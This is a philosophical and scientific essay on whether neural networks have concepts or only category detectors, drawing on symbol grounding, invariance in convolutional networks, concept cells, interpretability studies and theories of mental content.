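# Concepts, symbols and activations: whether a neural network contains concepts

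## Detectors, concepts and symbols

An artificial neural network is a computer system that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Researchers who look inside a trained network sometimes find activity that recurs whenever one kind of thing appears in the input. For example, the internal response may be much the same to a photograph of a bridge, to its name, and to a description of it in another language. Many researchers call such activity a concept. Others, including philosophers and cognitive scientists, reply that the network has merely learned to detect something, and that having a concept takes more. This dispute is older than language models and also concerns brains, which are networks too.

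Philosophers often write APPLE in capitals for the concept, to distinguish it from the word "apple" and from the fruit. The cognitive scientist Harnad writes in *Concepts*, a review of a book on the subject, that someone who has an idea of an apple can usually recognise one on sight, imagine what one looks like, and describe or define it well enough for a listener to recognise one too. Much of this can happen with no apple in the room. A person making a shopping list can think that apples bruise and tins are heavy, so the apples should go in the bag last.

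A category detector is an internal mechanism that responds to members of a category and not to other things. A fruit-sorting machine could contain an apple detector, which would be inactive while the belt was empty. A symbol is a token whose shape is arbitrary with respect to what it stands for, and which combines with other tokens by rules that act on shape. The word "apple" is a symbol because its letters do not resemble the fruit, and a person who has never seen an apple can copy the word or add an "s" to it without a mistake. Most parties could accept that a concept is a mental representation of a thing or kind that can recur in many thoughts, but they disagree about what else it requires.

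### How the three come apart

A thermostat detects temperature without having concepts or symbols. *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad's 1990 paper on how symbols get their meaning, uses the example of a thermostat that turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70. An observer can describe the thermostat as following a rule, but the rule is not written anywhere inside it. Harnad used the example to make a point about rules, and it also illustrates detection. The thermostat distinguishes cold rooms from warm ones, but it can use the difference only to throw a switch, and few people would say it has the concept COLD.

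Human hearing suggests that even a detector much better than a thermostat, in someone with plenty of concepts, need not supply a concept of what it detects. Shea (2024) points out in the encyclopedia entry *Concepts* that English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds /r/ and /l/, yet hearing /r/ does not require a representation of /r/ that the hearer could use in deliberate thought.

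A system can also use symbols without understanding them. Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more strings of characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Someone who already has a language might just manage it, since codebreakers do something similar by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language. Such a learner lacks grounding, which is a connection between a symbol and the things it stands for that does not depend on other symbols or an outside interpreter.

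The dictionary case is more contested than the thermostat. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, that a language model trained only on text seems to be in the learner's position, but they also report two replies. Some philosophers argue that a word can refer to a thing because of its history of use, so a model might inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. Others locate meaning in the relations among concepts, and observe that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although nobody can point to a clear example of either. If one of these replies is right, text may carry more meaning than Harnad allows. Neither reply implies that a person understands "apple" by copying it out or replacing it with its dictionary entry.

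People and animals also handle some categories without a name for them. Harnad's example is things bigger than a breadbox, which anyone can sort from things that are not, though no one has named the category. Most species capable of learning learn by trial and error how to respond correctly to different kinds of thing. Silver and Mitchell (2023) observe in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* that young children pick out their mother, or juice, before they share any label for them with adults. Researchers differ on whether such abilities amount to concepts. According to Shea, those who study animals often use the word for behaviour that generalises across a category, while philosophers and psychologists tend to require a representation that can take part in thinking.

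Brain recordings give some physical evidence that the brain treats a word differently from what it stands for. Silver and Mitchell distinguish the neural activity that encodes the written word "peach" from the activity that encodes what the word refers to. In recordings of people reading nouns, a trained classifier could tell how long the word was at 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appeared, but that information was gone by 300 milliseconds. Information about meaning built up more slowly. The recordings showed whether the word named a living thing from around 150 to 200 milliseconds and whether it named something graspable from 200 to 250, with more information about meaning appearing until about 450. Brain scans also show very similar activity for an English word, its Portuguese translation and a picture. However, being able to decode meaning from the later activity doesn't establish that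 the activity is a concept rather than the work of an excellent detector.

On Harnad's account, a system that reliably produces "horse" whenever a horse is in view has joined a detector to a name, but its output is still an arbitrary response to a class of inputs. Nothing yet justifies reading it as the statement "this is a horse", because the system shows no command of "this" or "is". Combined names, however, can serve as descriptions. With detectors for horses and for stripes, a system could use the string "horse & stripes" as a description of a zebra and identify the first one it saw.

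### What a neural network computes

A network consists of simple units in layers, with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

Here the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights, and *a* is the unit's activation, the number it outputs. A common choice of *f* leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit receives 0.9 and 0.5 over connections with weights 2 and −1, its sum is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is positive, so its activation is also 1.3. The activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. The activations of a whole layer, written as a list, form an activation vector. For a layer of a thousand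 units, this is a list of a thousand numbers, or equivalently a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

The weights start out random, and training corrects them. Suppose the unit above should have output 2 but fell short by 0.7. One simple rule changes each weight by the error times the incoming number times a small step size, say 0.1. This raises the weights by 0.063 and 0.035, and on the same input the unit now outputs about 1.37, slightly closer to 2. Backpropagation, the standard method for networks with hidden layers, works backwards from the output error to calculate how much each earlier weight contributed to it, then adjusts all the weights a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry illustrates the procedure with photographs of faces labelled "male" or "female"; photographs with and without apples would work too. Since the labels specify only the correct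 output, the corrections determine what the hidden units come to respond to.

Language models train on a task that needs no labels. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In a transformer, the usual design, each input token has its own activation vector, and each layer updates that vector with information from other tokens' vectors, weighted by their relevance. The vector for "it" can therefore gain information about the noun that "it" refers to.

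A network rarely stores what it learns in a single unit. NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text, learned to treat vowels and consonants differently, but it had no vowel unit or consonant unit. Analysis found a characteristic pattern for each, spread across all the hidden units. Such processing is sub-symbolic, meaning that it operates on units or numbers that do not individually stand for the things a thought is about. The word "John", taken out of the sentence "John loves Mary", still stands for John, but a single number taken out of an activation vector, such as 0.37, does not stand for anyone. The term "sub-symbolic" describes only the parts, so it leaves open whether the whole pattern stands for something, and whether it does so in the way a concept does.

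### The language of thought

The main rival picture of the mind is the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking uses internal representations with sentence-like structure, whose parts stand for things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a thinker has one mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals and another meaning that Moby Dick is a whale, and transforms them into a third, meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal. The hypothesis has medieval ancestors, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in 1975.

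The mental language is distinct from natural languages such as English and Spanish, and a thinker may not need to have learned one to have it. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, hold that if adults think in a mental language, infants and other species almost certainly do too. It counts as a language chiefly because its complex representations have constituents, which are parts that are present whenever the whole is present. They compare the phrase "a red dog" with a picture of a red dog. One can delete "red" from the phrase and keep the rest, but in the picture the patch that shows the colour also shows the dog. Constituents can also change places, so a thinker who can think that Louise called Abdel can think that Abdel called Louise.

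On this hypothesis, a word of the mental language corresponds roughly to a concept, which makes concepts harder to separate from symbols. The spoken word "apple" still differs from the concept APPLE, but APPLE is itself a mental symbol. A child who recognises juice before learning the word may therefore already have a symbol for it. In 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the hypothesis to argue against neural networks. They claimed that networks either fail to explain how thoughts recombine so freely or explain it only by being another way to build a symbol-processing machine.

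### Four answers

Some researchers hold that suitable activations are concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes a connectionist tradition in which concepts are distributed patterns that emerge across a network. Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Why Concepts Are (Probably) Vectors*, argue that vectors give a compelling account of human concepts. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sets out four approaches to concepts, one of which is based on invariance, the property of a response that stays the same when the input changes in some respect. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, more cautiously describe certain directions in a model's activation space as functionally analogous to concepts. They want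 evidence that such a direction both responds to the right things and affects what the model does.

Another answer is that activations can implement concepts if they have the right structure. This view suits those who accept that the brain is a network and think that, at a more abstract level of description, it is also a symbol processor. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) comes close to applying the idea to language models. In its four experiments, models learned logical concepts, composed them into rules and revised the rules in response to evidence, and they matched human learning better than symbolic models with built-in logic did. The paper concludes that if having logical concepts is part of what makes something a language of thought, some language models meet that criterion. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and a close fit to human behaviour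 does not by itself reveal the structure that produced it.

Those who think concepts belong only to a larger system that includes symbols would call an activation, at most, one component of having a concept. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, explains why the larger system might matter. Categorising starts with a stimulus, but thinking can start with a thought, and each concept involved then gives access to a large body of stored information. Requiring symbols is a further claim, which Silver and Mitchell would dispute. They see symbols mainly as tools for communication. People also use them to describe and guide their own thinking, but the thinking itself is sub-symbolic.

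The remaining proposal is to drop the word "concept". The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2009 that the things it covers have too little in common for the word to be useful in science. Harnad agrees and prefers to speak of category detectors and names. Shea would keep the word for the representation and call the varied information that goes with it a "conception".

### Settling the question by fiat

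It is easy to reach any of these answers without testing it. A concept is attributed by fiat when the attribution rests on a definition or a researcher's label, without a test that could have shown it false. Suppose someone finds a unit that responds to photographs of apples and labels it "APPLE concept" in a diagram. The response was observed, but the label adds a claim about thinking that the photographs did not test.

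Formal definitions can have the same effect. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), which develops a method for extracting concepts from language models, defines a concept as a hidden variable in the process that generates text. Each value of the variable corresponds to an attribute that people can interpret, such as tense or sentiment. The paper combines this definition with a model of how text arises to derive that a language model's activations approximate a mixture of information about those variables. The derivation may well be sound and the method useful, but the definition doesn't require inference or the ability to recombine thoughts, so a network could lack both and still have concepts in this sense. Silver and Mitchell are more open about their starting point. Their chapter includes, as a numbered assumption, that deep networks encode concepts in vectors of activity.

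Restrictive definitions of "concept" can settle the question as arbitrarily as permissive ones, though they attract less suspicion. Shea's entry defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. He has reasons for this definition, including the case of /r/ and /l/, and he allows that the same representations may occur in non-conscious processing. But if the definition is used to judge networks, anyone who holds that language models are not conscious can conclude that they have no concepts, whatever experiments on their activations show. Millière and Buckner make the broader point that background assumptions about meaning and representation, often unstated, determine which evidence counts. They note that machine-learning practitioners often use "representation" for any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input, while philosophers typically require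 that the system use the pattern and that the pattern can be wrong.

Everyone needs some definition of a concept, so the remedy is to say in advance what having APPLE should enable a network to do and what result would count against the claim that the network has it. For instance, if altering the supposed concept changed nothing the network wrote about apples, researchers would have to drop the label.

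## How a network learns to detect what stays the same

An apple detector has to give the same answer for a red apple at the top of a photograph and for a green one, half in shadow, at the bottom, although hardly any pixel has the same value in both pictures. In other words, its response has to be invariant. Write *x* for an input, *T* for a change made to it and *f* for the response. The response is invariant to that change when

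*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

for all the inputs in question. The definition always needs a *T*. A response may be invariant to position and still depend on size, or be invariant to the language of a text and still depend on its topic.

### A detector small enough to work by hand

A network can detect two dark pixels side by side anywhere in a strip of five by using a filter, which is a small set of weights that it applies at each position in turn. Here 1 is dark and 0 is light. A filter that adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbour gives 1, 2, 1, 0 on the strip 01100 and 0, 0, 1, 2 on 00011. If the network outputs only the largest sum, it outputs 2 for both strips, so the pair's position doesn't affect the output. For 01010, which has two dark pixels that don't touch, it outputs only 1.

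The strip 11111 gives 2, 2, 2, 2, so the largest value is again 2 and the detector accepts a solid bar as a pair. A different filter can fix this. It covers four pixels, adds the middle two and subtracts the outer two, with everything beyond the ends of the strip treated as 0. With this filter, 01100 and 00011 still give 2, but 11111 gives only 1. However, 11011, which contains two separate pairs, also gives 2.

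Perfect invariance is easy to achieve on its own. A detector that outputs 2 for every strip satisfies the equation for any *T*, but it detects nothing. A network has to learn to ignore some differences and respond to others, and the strips show how easily it can learn the first without the second.

### Filtering and pooling over many layers

Convolutional networks, for years the standard design for recognising images, repeat these two steps many times. A layer slides many filters across the picture, each with its own weights, and passes on only the positive results. A pooling step then takes the largest result within each small neighbourhood. The idea came from the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1962 described "simple" cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one place and angle, and "complex" cells that respond to the same edge over a range of places.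 In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima built artificial versions of both kinds of cell into a network, the Neocognitron, although he pooled by averaging.

Suppose the filters in the first layer respond to short edges. After pooling, a high value from a vertical-edge filter means there is a vertical edge near that position. A filter in the second layer can combine that value with one for a horizontal edge and so respond to a corner. Because its inputs give only approximate positions, it still responds when the edges have moved slightly relative to each other. Another pooling step makes the corner's position approximate too, and the third layer can combine corners into shapes. If every pooling step takes the larger of two neighbouring values and halves the number of positions, one value covers two of the original positions after the first step, four after the second and 32 after the fifth.

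Alternating filtering and pooling lets each layer detect how the parts are arranged before the next pooling step blurs that arrangement. A network could achieve the same tolerance by pooling each edge filter over the whole picture in one step, but its output would then record only that the picture contained some vertical and some horizontal edges. A square would give the same output as its four sides scattered about.

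Pooling can also combine different filters. If one filter responds to an upright edge and another to an edge that leans by ten degrees, a unit that takes the larger response responds strongly to both. Training sets the filters' weights, so it influences which changes the network tolerates. Tolerance to small shifts, however, is mostly built in, because the designer applies the same filters across the whole image.

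The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this process "transformational abstraction". Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, uses it to answer an old puzzle about general ideas. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed the notion that anyone could picture such a thing. Buckner treats each experience as a point in a space with one dimension for every difference the perceiver can register. A category is then a region of that space. Near the input, the regions for different categories are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, a comparison Buckner takes from the neuroscientist James DiCarlo and colleagues. Each layer untangles the regions a little, until a simple boundary can separate them. The region for triangles contains triangles of every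 shape, so on Buckner's reading nobody has to picture a single triangle that represents them all.

Buckner argues for graded tolerance of variation because exact invariance would be too strict a requirement. The number of apples in a bowl stays the same whatever order one counts them in, but chairs have nothing in common that is invariant in this way. He therefore defines abstraction by comparison. Relative to a set of classification tasks, one way of representing things is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require a system to overcome. Chairs were the hardest of the 20 categories in a standard photograph-labelling test from 2012, and the networks Buckner describes got between 50 and 70 per cent of them right, which was impressive at the time but still some way from invariance.

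The abstraction involves more than deleting details. Buckner cites a 2016 analysis which found that details such as an object's position or size were easiest to read from a network's deepest layers. So two apples in different places may produce noticeably different activation vectors there, while a unit that takes those vectors as input gives the same output for both. When someone claims that a network's response to apples is invariant, they may mean the whole vector or something computed from it, and it helps to ask which.

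Buckner leaves open whether filtering and pooling alone could discover properties such as number or logical validity, which stay the same however the objects are rearranged. He also concedes that later researchers studying simple and complex cells did not find the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel had assumed. He presents these networks as a model of a general kind of mechanism that brains may share.

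### Pulling members together and pushing categories apart

Training for classification also changes the distances between activation vectors. Psychologists call a similar effect in people categorical perception. For example, two greens look more alike than a green and a blue that are equally far apart on the spectrum. Colour boundaries are probably inborn, but learning can produce the effect too. When Robert Goldstone trained people in 1994 to sort stimuli that varied in size and brightness, they became worse at noticing small differences within a category and, in some cases, better at noticing differences across the boundary.

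Harnad (1995), in *Grounding Symbols in Sensorimotor Categories with Neural Networks*, looked for the effect in a network with three hidden units. The network first learned to reproduce lines of different lengths. Each line was a point in a three-dimensional space of activations, and Harnad's group measured the distances between the points. The network then learned to sort the same lines into short, medium and long. After this training, lines in the same category were closer together and lines in different categories were farther apart.

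We can see why with a single unit. Its activation is an S-shaped function, *f*(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), which squeezes any sum *s* into the range from 0 to 1. Its input is *s* = *w*(*x* − 2.5), where *x* is the length of a line. With *w* = 1, lines of length 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce activations of about 0.18, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82, so neighbouring lines are between 0.20 and 0.24 apart. Suppose we now train the unit to classify 1 and 2 as short and 3 and 4 as long. Raising *w* to 4 brings the output closer to the correct labels, and the activations become 0.00, 0.12, 0.88 and 1.00. Although the lines themselves haven't changed, the activations for the two short lines are now only 0.12 apart, while those for lines 2 and 3, on either side of the boundary, are 0.76 apart.

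Harnad calls the result trivial for a network of this type, and the arithmetic supports this. He finds it interesting as a possible explanation of the human effect. Perhaps we come to see things as more alike because we have had to sort them together. The result is also a reason for caution in the dispute about concepts, because a researcher who finds that all the apples lie close together in a network's activation space may have found little more than an effect of training the network to give them one label.

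The labels also determine which differences matter. Harnad (1987), in *Category Induction and Representation*, imagines a machine that only ever has to tell trees from animals, all in standard poses. It can count legs and call anything with one or none a tree. This rule works for the standard poses but fails on a stork standing on one leg. Harnad also describes a mushroom picker from Russia who has learned that the poisonous kind has spots. In America, where rain can wash the spots off a local toadstool, relying on that knowledge could kill him. Both examples illustrate a point from *There is no Concrete* (Harnad, 2003), that "the invariance is relative to the variance." Each learner had found a feature that stayed the same across the examples so far, but it was reliable only for ruling out the alternatives the learner had needed to exclude.

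### From pictures to names, and across languages

Some striking examples of invariance come from the human brain. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start, and researchers can use the electrodes to record from cells while the patient looks at pictures. Quiroga (2005) reports recordings from 993 units, each a single cell or a few cells that the electrode could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture. The review *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes one neuron that fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. A face, a written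 name and a spoken name have no shape in common, so the cell's response must reflect the patient having learned that they go together. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells.

Cells that respond to both a picture and the written name are a minority even among highly selective cells. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. They showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures, then made a short story from up to twelve that had drawn a response. In later tests, 314 units responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name. The proportion was 43 per cent in the amygdala and 12 per cent in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring region. Units responded to the names before the patients had seen the story, so the story did not create these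 responses.

The cells' responses also don't match their nicknames exactly. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* points out that the Aniston neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not to Aniston standing beside Brad Pitt. The Winfrey neuron responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Researchers disagree about how much visual detail such cells carry. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that neurons in this part of the brain mostly lack information about sensory features, which the neocortex supplies when someone remembers a person in full. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) challenge the classical view and report neurons that encode identity through facial features. A code for facial features would not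 by itself explain why a written name makes a cell fire, so both groups may be right about different cells.

Language models show a similar tolerance to changes of language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced the computation through "features", components of the model's activity that respond to a recognisable kind of input. Features related to smallness, to opposites and then to largeness were active in all three languages, while separate features tracked the language of the question and helped select the word for the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, the model produced a synonym in each language. They read the features from a substitute network that imitates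 the original imperfectly, so their description leaves out some of the model's processing. The shared features were also more directly connected to English words than to words in other languages.

Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025). They studied induction heads, the parts of a transformer that copy from earlier text by finding what followed a similar passage before. Some of these heads copy one token at a time. Others, which they call concept induction heads, copy whole words, and translation depends on them. When the researchers switched off the token-copying heads, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Transplanting the output of the concept heads from one prompt into another transferred a word's meaning but not its language. The models were trained to predict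 text, without labels marking "small" and "petit" as equivalent, and handling both words with some of the same machinery presumably made prediction easier.

### Invariances that people do not share

The first detector above could not tell 11111 from 01100. Large networks make similar mistakes, and researchers can construct them on purpose. Vision scientists use the word "metamers" for stimuli that differ physically but look the same, such as two mixtures of light that produce one colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. They recorded the activations that a natural photograph caused at one layer. Then they altered the pixels of a random noise image step by step, without changing the network's weights, until it caused nearly the same activations at that layer.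 Later layers get their input from the matched layer, so they match too, and the network gives the same answer for both images. If people shared the network's invariances, they should recognise the same kind of thing in the altered noise as in the photograph.

People mostly could not recognise the metamers. In one experiment, 22 people sorted metamers from five well-known image networks into 16 categories, and in another, 21 people did the same for five networks trained on larger datasets. When a metamer matched the original photograph at an early layer, people usually recognised the object, because the image still resembled the photograph. When the match was at the last layers, they did little better than chance (about 6 per cent), and many of the images looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as real photographs. The pattern was the same for two networks trained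 to recognise speech, in a test where 20 listeners had to pick the right word from 793.

Networks trained without labels failed as well, so the labels were not the cause. Image networks are known to tend to rely on texture, but reducing this tendency made no difference. In adversarial training, the network also learns from images with tiny changes calculated to make it give the wrong answer. People recognised late-layer metamers from networks trained this way more often, though still less often than ordinary photographs. Random changes of the same size did not produce this improvement.

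Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognise the same images that people did. Much of the mismatch with human vision therefore seems to be peculiar to each network. If the networks had all recognised the same strange images, they might have found some regularity that human vision misses. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested a consequence of this idea by generating images to match several networks at once. Late-layer metamers for a single network remained unrecognisable, while those for a group of four convolutional networks were recognisable. The study counted a metamer as recognisable if classifiers gave it the same label as the original, so the result is more direct evidence that networks share invariances with each other than that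 they share them with people.

One can object that nobody meets images that started as random noise. Buckner makes a similar point about adversarial examples: failures on unnatural images may not matter to an account of how perception works in natural conditions. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) partly meets the objection by searching among images from a generator trained on natural pictures. For a unit that responds to cups, for example, the search looked for images that kept the unit active while differing as much as possible from a reference image at some earlier stage of the network. Maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it at a deep layer changed the viewpoint or produced several objects instead of one. In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, adversarial training again made the images easier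 to recognise, but the advantage shrank as the search moved to deeper layers. So even with more natural images, people only partly shared the network's more abstract invariances.

People might also have private invariances. Feather and colleagues could not test this because their method needs access to every activation. They think such invariances are avoidable, because changes in training and design removed some of them from networks. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) uses behaviour to study people's invariances. A person views a scene, later sees a generated version, and says whether it is the same. A mistaken "same" indicates what the person had failed to retain.

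Other evidence shows more agreement between networks and people. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six networks with the same design but different training tasks, using judgements of face similarity from 864 people. Some of the face pairs were chosen because the networks disagreed about them. The networks that matched people best had learned to identify faces, to classify objects or to work out the physical causes of a face's appearance. These tasks all reward ignoring incidental variation. However, similarity judgements and metamers test different things. A network can judge the similarity of ordinary faces much as people do and still accept as a face an image that no person would.

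A network can pass the metamer test without recognising anything. One that copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be the original images. Failing the test is more informative, because it shows that a network's representation cannot by itself account for human recognition, although the brain might still contain that representation alongside others.

### What a constant response leaves open

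An invariant response shows that a system treats certain inputs alike, and when the inputs are as different as a face and a written name, their shapes cannot explain it. It does not show what the response represents. The Aniston neuron could stand for Aniston but sometimes respond to a colleague, or it could stand for the cast of *Friends* but fail to respond to some members. Seven pictures of Aniston are consistent with both possibilities, and even 150 pictures of other things leave most of the people the patient knows untested. Some researchers still identify concepts with invariants, but this proposal needs more structure than a single constant response provides.

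Even a flawless detector does not register how many instances there are or whether one is the same as before. The repaired filter gave 2 for both 01100 and 11011, because taking the maximum discards the number of pairs. A person who has the concept of an apple can think that there is another apple in the bowl, or that this is the same apple as yesterday. An output that indicates only that an apple is present supports neither thought. This is consistent with Buckner's account, which covers how a system represents categories for itself and sets aside the more demanding notion of a concept, with shared standards for using it correctly.

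The recordings by Niediek and colleagues show more than detection. When the patients retold the story from memory, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more while the patient was recalling the item that the cell responds to than while recalling the others. The cells did this in the five seconds before the picture came back on the screen, so they weren't responding to anything visible. But the patients had learned the story shortly before and were about to name the item, and a cell could help retrieve a name without contributing to any further thought about the item.

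## What a concept must do that a detector need not

Someone who has the concept of an apple can mistake a pear for one, think about apples when none are in sight, combine that thought with others and draw conclusions from it. Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities separates a concept from mere detection, so a network could meet one proposed standard and fail another.

### Getting it wrong

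A person who mistakes a pear for an apple in a dim kitchen has a false thought about an apple. It would be odd to credit her with a true thought about something that is either an apple or a pear. Explaining why is hard, and philosophers often discuss the problem using the example of a frog. A passing fly puts the frog's brain into a state that makes the frog shoot out its tongue. A small metal pellet can cause the same state, and the frog then swallows it. Most people would say the frog mistook the pellet for a fly.

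The simplest causal theory of representation, which Fodor called the "crude causal theory", does not allow for such a mistake. *Covariance II* explains that, on this theory, a type of mental symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. Flies and pellets both reliably cause the frog's state, so the state stands for flies-or-pellets and the frog made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent mistake, because anything that reliably causes the state is among the things it stands for.

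If a dog and a blow to the head can both cause the same thought, a causal theory of mental content has to explain why the thought means *dog* and not *dog-or-blow-to-the-head*. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, which gives this example, traces the best-known form of the problem to a paper he wrote in 1984.

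The philosopher Fred Dretske developed one response, which appeals to function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, and perhaps the frog's state still has the function of locating flies even when a pellet triggers it. But natural selection may not determine exactly what the state's function is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a rival hypothesis, that the frog's eye evolved to locate black spots. Frogs that snapped at black spots got fed because flies look like black spots, so under this hypothesis a frog that responds to a black pellet is not making a mistake.

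Shapiro (1992), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, quotes Fodor's verdict on teleology, the appeal to function: "piling on the teleology just doesn't help with the disjunction problem". Shapiro points out that Fodor conflated this with the separate claim that functions do not give a state one definite meaning. A function could make error possible without settling what the state means. If the frog snaps when there is neither a fly nor a black spot in front of it, it has made a mistake whether its state means "fly" or "black spot". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to settle the meaning, and still counts this indeterminacy among the most serious objections to theories that base meaning on function.

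Fodor's own solution was to ask which cause depends on the other. A fox at dusk can make someone think of a dog, but only because dogs cause that thought. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. Fodor concluded that the thought means *dog*.

Artificial detectors raise the same problem. For Harnad's leg-counting machine, "tree" and "thing with fewer than two legs" were equally good descriptions of what it had learned to detect. Its response to a stork standing on one leg is a mistake if it means *tree* but correct if it means *fewer than two legs*, and the pattern of responses doesn't determine which it means. Training on the label "tree" may give the machine the function of detecting trees, but that claim faces the same objections as in the frog's case.

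### Thinking about what is absent

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in 2009 that a creature has concepts if and only if it can recombine its representations into many thoughts and entertain those thoughts without facing the situations they represent. Such a creature can consider how to reach food that it can't see, or what it would do if a predator came. Shea also emphasises thinking that isn't prompted by a current stimulus.

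An apple detector makes an error if it is active when no apple is present. Someone at home who decides to buy apples is also thinking of apples when none are present, but has not made a mistake. The difference must lie in what the system does with the activity. The shopper writes "apples" on a list and does not try to bite into one, whereas the frog, as described, can use its state only to snap.

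Independence from the stimulus comes in degrees. Infants can keep track of an object that has gone behind a screen, but they saw it a moment earlier. The concept cells that fired before a picture reappeared fired while patients were retelling a story they had just learned. A person can wonder whether apples grow in Iceland without any such prompt. For a language model trained only on text, no apple is ever present, so a fair equivalent might be apple-related activity that affects what the model writes even though apples do not appear in the preceding text.

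### Recombining freely

Camp's proposal builds on an older requirement, which Gareth Evans set out in his 1982 book *The Varieties of Reference*. According to his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* can also think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have an idea of, and that *b* is *F*, for every other thing *b* they can think of. So a person who can think that the apple is bruised and that the tin is heavy can also think that the apple is heavy and that the tin is bruised. Evans allowed an exception for combinations that make no sense. "Julius Caesar is a prime number" is a standard example, although Camp argued in 2004 that people can think even that.

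Evans regarded thinking that the apple is bruised as using two abilities together, one for thinking of the apple and one for thinking of things as bruised. If a creature could never use either ability without the other, there would be little reason to say that it had two. A thinker with ideas of ten things and ten properties has twenty abilities, which can combine to form a hundred simple thoughts. A system with a separate detector for each combination would need a hundred detectors, and ten more for each new property.

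Vervet monkeys, which respond differently to different kinds of predator, show how little recombination a useful system may need. Camp (2021) describes each type of predator as leading to a type of action through its own type of representation. She agrees that this is a system, because the cases share a pattern, but she finds its systematicity "quite thin", since each type of representation is an independent unit. A monkey might have excellent detectors for eagles and leopards but no way to represent that an eagle is asleep.

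Schneider and Katz (2011), in *Rethinking the language of thought*, add that recombination has no obvious upper limit. Their example is the thought that the beer in Munich is better than on Mars, which readers understand at once although few will have had it before. Fodor argued that a mind could not easily learn to recombine its thoughts from experience of the world, because the world is less systematic than the mind. John's loving Mary does not make it likely that Mary loves John, but everyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

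The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that learning a language might make a mind systematic. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how a mind could learn a language that expresses both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" if it could think only the first. Language models are a test of this reply because they begin with random weights and learn from text.

### Drawing conclusions

Robert Brandom, developing ideas of Wilfrid Sellars, asks what distinguishes a person who reports that something is red from a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Even if the parrot is as accurate as the person, it does not take its remark to imply that the thing is coloured or to rule out that the thing is green, and it would not accept "It's scarlet" as a reason for saying "It's red". The person does all three. According to Brandom, the person has the concept RED because they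 treat the report as a reason for some claims and a conclusion from others.

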